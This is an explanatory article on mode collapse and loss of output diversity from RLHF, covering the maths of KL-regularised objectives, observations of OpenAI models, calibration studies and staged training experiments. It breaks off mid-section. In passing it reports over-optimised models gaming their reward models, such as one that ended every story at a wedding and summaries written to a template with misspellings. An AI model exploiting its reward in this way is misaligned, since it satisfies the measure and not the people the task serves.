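# Mode collapse and loss of output diversity caused by RLHF

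## What the 2023 survey claims and what the mathematics of RLHF implies

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Two runs on the same question therefore tend to produce different answers, and how much they differ depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main methods companies use to turn language models into chat assistants, tends to narrow that spread. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers or patterns although many others would be acceptable.

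Wikipedia's *Mode collapse* traces the term to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, a region where many of the examples lie. A generative adversarial network trained on photographs of many kinds of animal might end up producing only dogs. The pseudonymous researcher janus popularised the term for language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post about an OpenAI model that kept giving nearly identical answers.

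### From text prediction to RLHF

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Its probabilities follow the frequencies in that text, so if writers finish a sentence in five ways, a good base model gives each ending a probability roughly equal to how often writers use it. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on examples of good answers so that it replies to a question instead of, say, continuing with more questions.

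Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define RLHF as a combination of three processes: collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the language model against it. Usually, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a single score. A common version turns the gap d between two scores into a predicted probability, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 0.1 gives about 52.5%. In the reinforcement learning (RL) step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

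The score alone makes a poor target. Without some restraint, Casper and colleagues note, models often learn to produce nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model that RLHF starts from, which is normally the one that SFT produced. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

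where x is the prompt, the sum runs over all possible answers y, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π puts probability on answers that are rare under π_ref. A weight β sets how much the penalty counts.

Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) · log π(y|x), measures how spread out a distribution is. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain answer has an entropy of zero. Temperature is a setting people choose when sampling from a trained model, and it doesn't change the model's weights. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Values of T above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 sharpen it.

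### The survey's claim and its rating

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into those with the human feedback, the reward model, and the policy (the model being trained). They list "RL contributes to mode collapse" among the policy problems (section 3.3.3). Problems in this group can occur even when the fitted reward accurately reflects what evaluators think, so on this account better raters would not fix mode collapse.

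The survey's core claim is that RL fine-tuning reduces the diversity of a model's samples, and it cites four earlier papers for this. Casper and colleagues also cite two findings about other properties. OpenAI reported that RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between the probability a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right, and another group found that RLHF models expressed a narrow range of political views. Sample diversity, calibration and range of opinion can vary separately. For example, a model that always gives the same correct answer with full confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no diversity.

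The 2023 survey describes mode collapse as "plausibly due in part" to the change from supervised prediction to RL. Supervised prediction teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training text, while RL favours giving high-scoring answers with high probability. The survey does not estimate how much of the loss of diversity comes from RL and how much SFT had already caused.

The survey labels each problem either fundamental or tractable. Developers could overcome a fundamental problem only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, but should be able to solve a tractable one with better methods within RLHF. The survey labels mode collapse tractable, and its only justification is a sentence in an appendix stating that forms of RL that optimise for matching a distribution "in desired instances" can address it. Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft and flag several of their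 ratings as marginal, though not this one. The label also depends partly on the survey's broad definition of RLHF as any combination of feedback, reward model and policy optimisation. Under that definition, a developer could replace the training objective with something quite different and still be doing RLHF.

### When a narrow distribution is the right one

Casper and colleagues include the qualification "in desired instances" because they do not think the loss of diversity is always bad. If a model assigns 90% probability to "yes" and 10% to "no" as the answer to a question, sampling at temperature 1 would produce "yes" about nine times in ten and "no" the rest of the time. This accurately reflects the model's uncertainty but is a poor way to answer the question. Answering "probably" every time is better, even though the output has collapsed completely onto one answer.

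The example depends on the model collapsing onto the right answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. Saying "yes" every time then earns 0.9 points on average, while the nine-to-one mixture earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Training will therefore favour a flat "yes", and the output will no longer express doubt unless raters score "probably" even higher. Paul Christiano, who had worked on language models at OpenAI, gave nearly the same example, with 80% instead of 90%, in an early reply to *Mysteries of mode collapse*. He doubted that the model under discussion was competent enough to say "probably" and thought it would just say "yes" every time.

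Other preferences concern the whole set of answers, and the survey's example is gender balance. If a thousand people each ask for a short story about a surgeon, there is nothing wrong with any one story being about a man, but it is a problem if all thousand are.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) go further in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They argue that even with a perfect reward and a truly best answer, nobody would want a model that generates only that answer. This is easy to dispute for a translation or a summary, where the user needs one good output. They grant in a footnote that there is a case for the other side, but they still see uses for the full distribution in such tasks. People can read the model's uncertainty from it, and some methods draw many answers and choose among them, for instance by taking the most common result of several attempts at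 a problem, which doesn't help if every attempt is the same. One could also reply that anyone who wants variety should write it into the objective, which is roughly the assumption behind the tractable rating.

### The optimum of the RLHF objective

For a given prompt x, RLHF searches for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x,y) is the reward model's score for answer y and E is the average over answers drawn from π. Start with β = 0, so that only the average score counts. An average cannot exceed the highest value in it, so the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on the answers that tie for the top. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that a better reward or more thorough exploration during training would not remove it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement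 Learning* (2026) locates the pressure in the same place, the maximising of expected reward, and treats the KL term as something that merely pushes back.

With β above zero, the average and the penalty combine into a single sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ].

The product in the denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), gives a proper distribution,

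π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as the result of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

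Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, since the sum runs over every possible answer, but it cancels in a comparison of two answers a and b:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [ π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) ] · exp( (r(x,a) − r(x,b)) / β ).

Suppose the reference model gives four answers probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the second answer scores 0.1 higher than the other three, which score the same.

| | Reference model | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
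|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 40% | 38% | 14% |
| Second answer (scores 0.1 higher) | 30% | 34% | 76% |
| Third answer | 20% | 19% | 7% |
| Fourth answer | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| Entropy | 1.85 bits | 1.83 bits | 1.13 bits |

At β = 0.5, the second answer's odds against each of the others rise by a factor of e^0.2, about 1.22, and the first answer stays in the lead. At β = 0.05, the factor is e^2, about 7.4, and the second answer makes up a three-to-one majority of the output. Yet on the preference scale described earlier, a gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of people prefer the second answer to any one of the others.

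The KL penalty permits this because dropping answers increases the penalty only slightly. If the model always gave the second answer, the divergence would be log(1/0.3), about 1.2, and at β = 0.05 the penalty would be 0.06. If the other answers score zero, the objective is 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04, compared with 0.03 for the unchanged reference model. Total collapse therefore scores higher than no change, though it is not the optimum here.

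If all four answers score the same, the exponential factor is 1 and the shares stay at 40, 30, 20 and 10% whatever the value of β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that equal scores are common when a program checks whether an answer is correct. Lowering β then doesn't improve the odds of a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives against a correct answer that it often gives. When scores differ, a weak penalty leaves effectively one answer. At β = 0.001, a value they mention as an example, a score gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. They conclude that collapse follows from the objective itself, whichever algorithm optimises it.

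Korbak and colleagues had used the same optimum to explain why RLHF *preserves* diversity. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the outcome depends on the size of β relative to the gaps between scores. π* stays close to the reference model when β is large and approaches the single best answer as β shrinks. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a third reading, which seems weaker. It proves that π* gives every answer a nonzero probability whenever the reference model does, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be very small. In the four-answer example at β = 0.01, the second answer has 99.99% of the probability, and the other three together appear about once in ten thousand draws.

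Raising the temperature does not restore the reference model's distribution either. If each of the four answers is a single token, sampling the β = 0.05 optimum at T = 2 gives the second answer a probability of 52%, still far above its original 30%, while the fourth already exceeds its original 10%. This happens because temperature flattens the reference model's own proportions along with the effect of the reward.

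Those proportions matter when deciding whether RLHF caused a loss of diversity. If an answer has vanished from the reference model (π_ref = 0), no reward can bring it back. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) make this point in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* about a training method whose target has the same form as π*, which can only keep or reweight modes that the frozen reference already contains. They also show how SFT can lose a mode. If a model keeps a share w of its probability on an old kind of answer while it trains only on new examples of another kind, the loss contains a term log[1/(1 − w)], which is smallest at w = 0. Their setting is deliberately simple, with two modes and training to the optimum, and a short SFT run on varied examples may reduce the old mode far less. Still, their result shows that a model that is narrow after RLHF may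 have been narrow before it. Casper and colleagues list such inheritance as a separate problem, also tractable, that better base models could address.

These results describe where training would end if it reached the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats them as only suggestive of what happens in practice, where an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. A run that stops early may keep more variety than π* has. It may also keep less, since RL learns only from the answers the model happens to sample, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe how a mode can starve when small batches contain no example of it. The formula gives the direction in which training pushes diversity, but how much a particular model loses has to be measured.

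### Why the reward offers no protection

The reward r(x,y) depends only on a prompt x and one answer y, not on how often the model gives that answer, so the thousandth copy of a story gets the same reward as the first. The average reward is a probability-weighted sum of the rewards for individual answers, so spreading probability over several answers can never raise it above the reward for the best one. The KL term does depend on the whole distribution, but it measures distance from the reference model. If nine in ten of the reference model's surgeon stories are about men, the penalty discourages a shift to an even split as well as a shift to only men.

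Raters are in the same position. Someone comparing two stories cannot know that the better one will also reach a thousand other people. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, offers this as a reason the problem persists, because the gain in quality is obvious from the first answer but the loss of diversity is visible only across many outputs.

In his reply to janus, Christiano wrote that a reward that depends on a prompt and a completion cannot depend on the distribution of outputs. People's actual preferences do depend on that distribution, he argued, because a deployed model works in a world that contains other copies of itself. He thought RLHF would still arrive at a reasonable randomised strategy in the limit, though perhaps only with orders of magnitude more labels. He did not consider the issue conceptually complicated, but he expected the work to be technically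 "gnarly", in both the training loss and the learning problem. He thought OpenAI should want to fix it, with a priority that depended on how often customers cared.

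## Observations of released models

Most early evidence of mode collapse came from people who used a finished model and noticed that it kept repeating itself. janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022) shaped much of the later discussion. Its title originally included the words "due to RLHF", but RLHF was not the cause in the main model it described.

### A model with favourite answers

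janus compared two models that OpenAI offered at the time: davinci, an older text predictor, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus entered "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied again and again that there is no one answer to the question, with only small changes of wording, even at temperature 1. It frequently gave individual tokens a probability above 99%. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same reply.

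The pattern is easier to measure with random numbers. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When janus reworded the request, the favourite sometimes changed to 33 or 42, but it usually received between 10 and 70% of the probability, compared with about 1% in an even spread. People are also poor at picking random numbers, so a good predictor of human text should not be perfectly even. janus therefore also asked for the result of a fair die roll, and text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, the model's distribution was fairly flat, flatter than davinci's. Training had evidently not removed its ability to spread probability, at least in that format.

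Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the answers about bugs, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense, though they followed the usual template until the first nonsensical word. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that at temperature 1 the template's next token has 99% of the probability, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%. At 1.4, the template token still has 91%. At 1.9, it has 39%, the sensible alternatives share only 10%, and the nonsensical tokens share 51%.

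janus called these templates attractors, a term for states to which a system returns after a disturbance. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, the answer about bugs ended by leaving each individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus then rewrote the second sentence so that it accused believers in bugs of mistaking shadows for substance, and had the model continue from there. The final sentence came back word for word. Another alteration did break the pattern, and the model concluded that bugs probably are real. janus found no such attractors in davinci, even at low temperatures, and took this as a sign that text-davinci-002 differed from a text predictor by more than an effective drop in temperature.

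The post also retells a story from Paul Christiano about a model that OpenAI had accidentally optimised too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model ended every piece of fiction it continued at a wedding party. It usually got there through a plausible plot, but at least once it inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. This account is second-hand, and the reward measured positive sentiment rather than human preference. A better-documented case comes from OpenAI's published research on summarisation, where a model over-optimised against a reward model trained on human feedback wrote its summaries to one template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees". Both models had been optimised well past the point at which a developer would normally stop.

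### The correction and the attempt to replicate

janus later added a correction, after several credible sources reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation described the method as SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The best-known example of collapse "due to RLHF" was therefore a supervised model. RLHF may still have influenced it indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, SFT could have copied their habits.

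In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the original work, published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. By then OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which it did train with RLHF. This model did not collapse onto 97. Across four random-number prompts, two from janus and two new, the researchers found that the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the models trained further.

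They also tried a prompt about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, which text-davinci-002 had repeatedly ended with the lawyer leaving. The older davinci model ended it that way in six of their ten samples, so instruction training may not have caused the repeated ending. However, they sampled at temperature 0.3, which sharpens any model's output and so biased the test somewhat toward repeated endings. They suggested that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy close to its starting point, while ordinary SFT has no such restraint. That argument depends on the penalty being strong enough.

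A commenter objected that next-token entropy is the wrong thing to measure. A chess grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent may have many equally good moves at every turn, all of which win. Similarly, if a thousand stories reach a wedding by different routes and in different words, the entropy at a typical token may be as high as ever, even though the entropy over endings is zero. When generating poetry, the commenter found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive than text-davinci-002 and harder to steer away from its default style.

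The commenter proposed comparing whole samples through embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model computes to represent a text's meaning. One of the Conjecture researchers had already tried this and given up because the embeddings placed similar completions far apart. The objection still seems right, because a flat distribution over random numbers is little evidence of how varied a model's stories are. A late addition to the Conjecture post conceded that OpenAI's then-new report on GPT-4 did show an RLHF model with more concentrated probabilities than its base model.

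### Calibration before and after post-training

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share that is correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps,

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · | accuracy_m − confidence_m |,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

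OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's calibration before and after post-training on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer option with how often those options were correct. The base model was close to perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

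GPT-4 could have become overconfident without losing knowledge. OpenAI found that the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Training a model to give the best answer, as in the earlier "probably" example, encourages it to put all its probability on its best guess, which a calibration plot will show as overconfidence.

Sharpening alone could produce an error of about the reported size, 0.074. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU correctly. If it had always assigned 100% probability to its top choice, it would have overrated that option by 0.136 on average and underrated the other three by a combined 0.136, an average error of 0.068 across the four options. This comparison is rough because accuracy on the subset may have been different. Whatever the cause, if a model assigns 100% to every answer it gives, users cannot use its probabilities to tell which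 answers are doubtful.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured expected calibration errors (ECE) of 14 to 20% on multiple-choice questions in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report that one was trained with RLHF and the other three with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They call the problem universal, but they deliberately picked models with notably poor calibration, and they mention that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests. Their figures therefore show how severe the problem can be but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

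When Xiao and colleagues tried to repair the damage, adjusting a single temperature removed between 42 and 60% of the error without changing any answer, so a good part of the damage was uniform sharpening. (Temperature works better here than it did for janus because the calculation covers only four options, with no long tail of nonsense.) Further training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions reduced the error to between 2 and 7% and slightly raised accuracy. They tested this only on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the repair would carry over to free-form answers.

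Free-form answers need a different measure, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. This ties calibration to diversity. If a model gives the same answer all 50 times but is right on only 70% of such questions, its answers vary too little for its accuracy.

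Across more than 650 experiments, base models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to their training loss. If a text predictor were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its top answers, and they argue that training should find such easy improvements. SFT uses the same kind of loss, but the rewards in RLHF need not penalise a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

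Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This points to preference training as the cause, although the comparison covers only one family of models. Calibration in base models also depended on how they answered, and they became underconfident on maths problems when they wrote out their reasoning first. The right answer was nearly always the most common among the 50 samples, but often without a large share of them.

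Chatbot users seldom see these probabilities and may instead ask the model how sure it is. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. Two SFT models gave a range of scores, while their preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones. A likely reason is that reward models favour confidence. When the researchers attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same answer, one reward model scored the high-confidence version higher in 2,884 of 2,973 cases. Even when the test data marked the answer as the worse of a pair, it did so in 2,598 of 2,972 cases.

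The calibration errors in the same paper are mixed, although its summary reports that standard RLHF made calibration worse. For Llama3-8B, RLHF lowered the error in 9 of 12 comparisons with the SFT model. For Mistral-7B, it raised the error in 8 of 12, always by less than 0.02. Much of Llama's improvement probably came from answering more questions correctly. On grade-school maths with written-out reasoning, its share of wrong answers fell from 45% to 26%, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. The error nearly equals the share of wrong answers in both versions, which suggests that the model claimed near-total confidence on almost every question even before RLHF.

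The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-trained models only in that format, which leaves open whether they are miscalibrated outside it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the overconfidence to the conversation, because these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user. It also notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Training for high scores on such benchmarks will encourage confident guessing, with or without human feedback.

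### Opinions, metaphors and facts

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the finding on political views that Casper and colleagues cite. It put questions from US opinion polls to language models and compared the probabilities they gave each answer with the public's responses. The model text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, although Americans were divided. This result is harder to defend as the model's best guess, since a poll question about approval has no correct answer.

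*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended queries from a set of about 26,000 collected in real chatbot conversations. It drew 50 answers per model for each query and measured how similar their embeddings were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page, and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

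Jiang and colleagues exaggerate when they describe their settings as maximally aggressive sampling. They used temperature 1 and kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, which itself reduces variety. In a second test, they raised the temperature to 2 and dropped every token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. Repetition fell, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

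Researchers now disagree about how much sameness these numbers represent. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers appear to form two clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the responses in several ways, including by labelling what each one compared time to, and none of the analyses supported two clusters.

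Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline of randomly paired answers to unrelated prompts. Those pairs have similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same question will be closer because they share a subject. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues find that some of the effect survives the comparison with unrelated prompts, and that changing the prompt reliably increases measured diversity. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. The verbatim overlaps are hard to explain away, but a similarity of 0.8 means little without a score for a group of human writers on the same prompts.

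*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a study led by the university in which researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. They extracted about 70 million claims from the answers. Even the most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, gave at least 18.7% less varied information than a Google search. Newer models tended to make more varied claims than those released up to three years earlier, so the gap has been narrowing. This trend is some evidence against the idea that each round of heavier post-training narrows models further, but it isn't conclusive because much else changed between releases. Google search is also a demanding comparison for a single model because it returns pages by many authors.

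### Undisclosed training and missing base models

Neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor the Copenhagen comparison can show how much of the sameness RLHF caused. A base model may already tend to compare time to a river because people do. SFT may have taught a standard format, and RLHF may have strengthened it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data, or text generated by other models, may explain why different companies' models resemble each other, but they cannot check this because the companies keep training details private.

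The GPT-4 plots include the base model but do not show the stages of post-training separately. OpenAI said that it had used RLHF but withheld further details of the training method and data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise in calibration error came from SFT and how much from RL. Repeating the comparison independently became harder in March 2023, when OpenAI began withdrawing access to code-davinci-002, the base model behind text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI also did not offer the GPT-4 base model through its public interface. To separate the effects of the training stages, researchers need the versions of a model saved between them, which some developers of open models publish.

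## Controlled experiments on which training stage narrows outputs

Researchers can give the same prompts to copies of a model from each stage of training and compare how varied the answers are. The result depends partly on what they count as variety.

### Three measures of diversity

The simplest measure counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a set of answers, with a correction for length. It captures differences in wording but not in meaning.

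Embedding distance reflects meaning more closely. It is 1 minus the average similarity between the answers' embeddings, so the similarity of 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues often found between chatbot answers corresponds to a distance of 0.2. Embedding models differ, so figures from separate papers are only roughly comparable. A contradiction score uses a language model to classify whether one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score rises with contradictions and falls with implications, so "Coffee is good for you" and "Coffee is bad for you" count as very different even though they share a subject and most of their words.

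Each measure gives per-input diversity when applied to repeated answers to one prompt, and cross-input diversity when applied to one answer to each of many prompts. The OpenAI model that ended every story at a wedding had low cross-input diversity, at least in its endings.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), an early study of a controlled training pipeline, also distinguished the diversity of next-token predictions from that of finished outputs. It reports that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. This difference supports the objection to Conjecture's random-number test, which measured only next-token entropy.

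### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the base model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They trained the SFT version on about 120,000 posts with summaries. For the RLHF version, they fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and trained the SFT model against it with a KL weight β of 0.05. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 summaries and the reward model selects one. This method uses the same reward model without RL, which helps separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of RL training.

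Kirk and colleagues then drew 16 summaries at temperature 1 for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model had much lower per-input diversity than the SFT model in word sequences and embedding distance, while the contradiction score hardly differed. They show the LLaMA results only as plots, but they give exact figures for OPT, a second model family that they trained at five sizes. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

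| Measure | Per-input, SFT | Per-input, RLHF | Cross-input, SFT | Cross-input, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction score | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

An embedding distance of 0.06 means an average similarity of 0.94, so the RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary 16 times. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that variety matters less for summarisation than for a chatbot.

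The evidence on cross-input diversity is weaker. RLHF reduced it slightly in LLaMA, while best-of-16 sampling kept it at or above the SFT level when measured by word sequences and embedding distance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the drop, and they describe the result as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model produce similar text whatever the input. The OPT figures don't support such a general claim. At 125 million parameters, RLHF cut the cross-input embedding distance from 0.73 to 0.63, but at 6.7 billion there was no gap on any measure.

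Kirk and colleagues also trained LLaMA with KL penalty weights of 0.01, 0.5 and 1.0. In these runs, higher weights gave less diversity and generally worse summaries, although the formula for the optimum implies that they should preserve more variety. The runs probably ended some way from the optimum, but the researchers offer no theoretical explanation.

RLHF produced less varied but better answers than SFT. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's output with a reference answer. The RLHF model beat the SFT model on both Reddit posts and news articles, though both models did worse on news, which the summarisation training had not included, by a similar amount. In a separate test on following instructions, RLHF's lead over SFT grew by about 3.5 percentage points on a new set of requests. On requests with several steps, RLHF maintained its performance much better than SFT did.

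The news result depends on GPT-4 being a good judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time. Human labellers preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but the human ratings don't support RLHF's advantage on news.

The study's design limits the causal conclusions it can support. The diversity comparisons start from the SFT model, so they leave out any diversity that SFT had already removed from the base model. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in diversity between the instruction-following models. They suspect that their measures suit short texts better than long answers, and RLHF answers tend to be longer. Another possible reason is that these models came from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, whose SFT model was trained on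 answers written by text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. The SFT baseline may therefore have inherited some effects of RLHF.

### Thirteen versions of one model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the base model and later versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the copies saved after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks including summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values.

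The versions follow three training routes from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked examples from two other models. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through DPO and RL. The RL-Zero models went through RL only. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

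| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Instruct training began with the SFT version of the Think model, not with the base model. That version had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and another round of SFT on broader data raised it to 62%. The 38% loss in the table's Instruct row therefore combines a larger earlier loss with a partial recovery.

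SFT can therefore increase the diversity of a model's outputs as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss of diversity in Think to its data, since two teacher models with related training will tend to give similar answers. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) also found that fine-tuning on model-written text from several sources can preserve more of a model's output diversity. The Olmo comparison doesn't prove that the variety of sources explains the difference, because the Instruct data also left out the written reasoning and the model had already been through one round of SFT.

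The RL stage here rewards answers that a program can check, with no reward model fitted to human preferences and no KL penalty, so it is not RLHF. DPO is closer to RLHF because it aims at the same optimum, though some of its preference data here came from a GPT model acting as judge. DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity on the Instruct route. On one set of news articles, it cut the embedding distance between summaries from 0.22 to 0.08.

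The 93% figure for RL-Zero is weak evidence that RL on its own is nearly harmless, because these models had changed little from the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model got 56% right at the first attempt and the RL-Zero models got between 50 and 61%, compared with 93% for the final Think model. A judge model also rated their stories about as good as the base model's. RL did narrow outputs sharply in one case, the Instruct model's RL stage, which removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to a reward that favoured the most common correct method.

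Counting word sequences alone would have hidden much of the loss of diversity. On story prompts, word-sequence diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning the stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, to test whether the format was reducing diversity. On summaries, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 for Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 for news articles. These increases contradict their report that diversity never recovered. However, quality fell steeply on the news articles, so some of the extra variety may have been bad summaries. On most other tasks, removing the reasoning made little difference.

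### Whether the lost variety was worth keeping

A model that makes many different arithmetic errors will produce varied answers, and losing that variety is not a problem. To test how much of the lost diversity came from errors, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If training only removes errors, the correct answers should stay as far apart as before.

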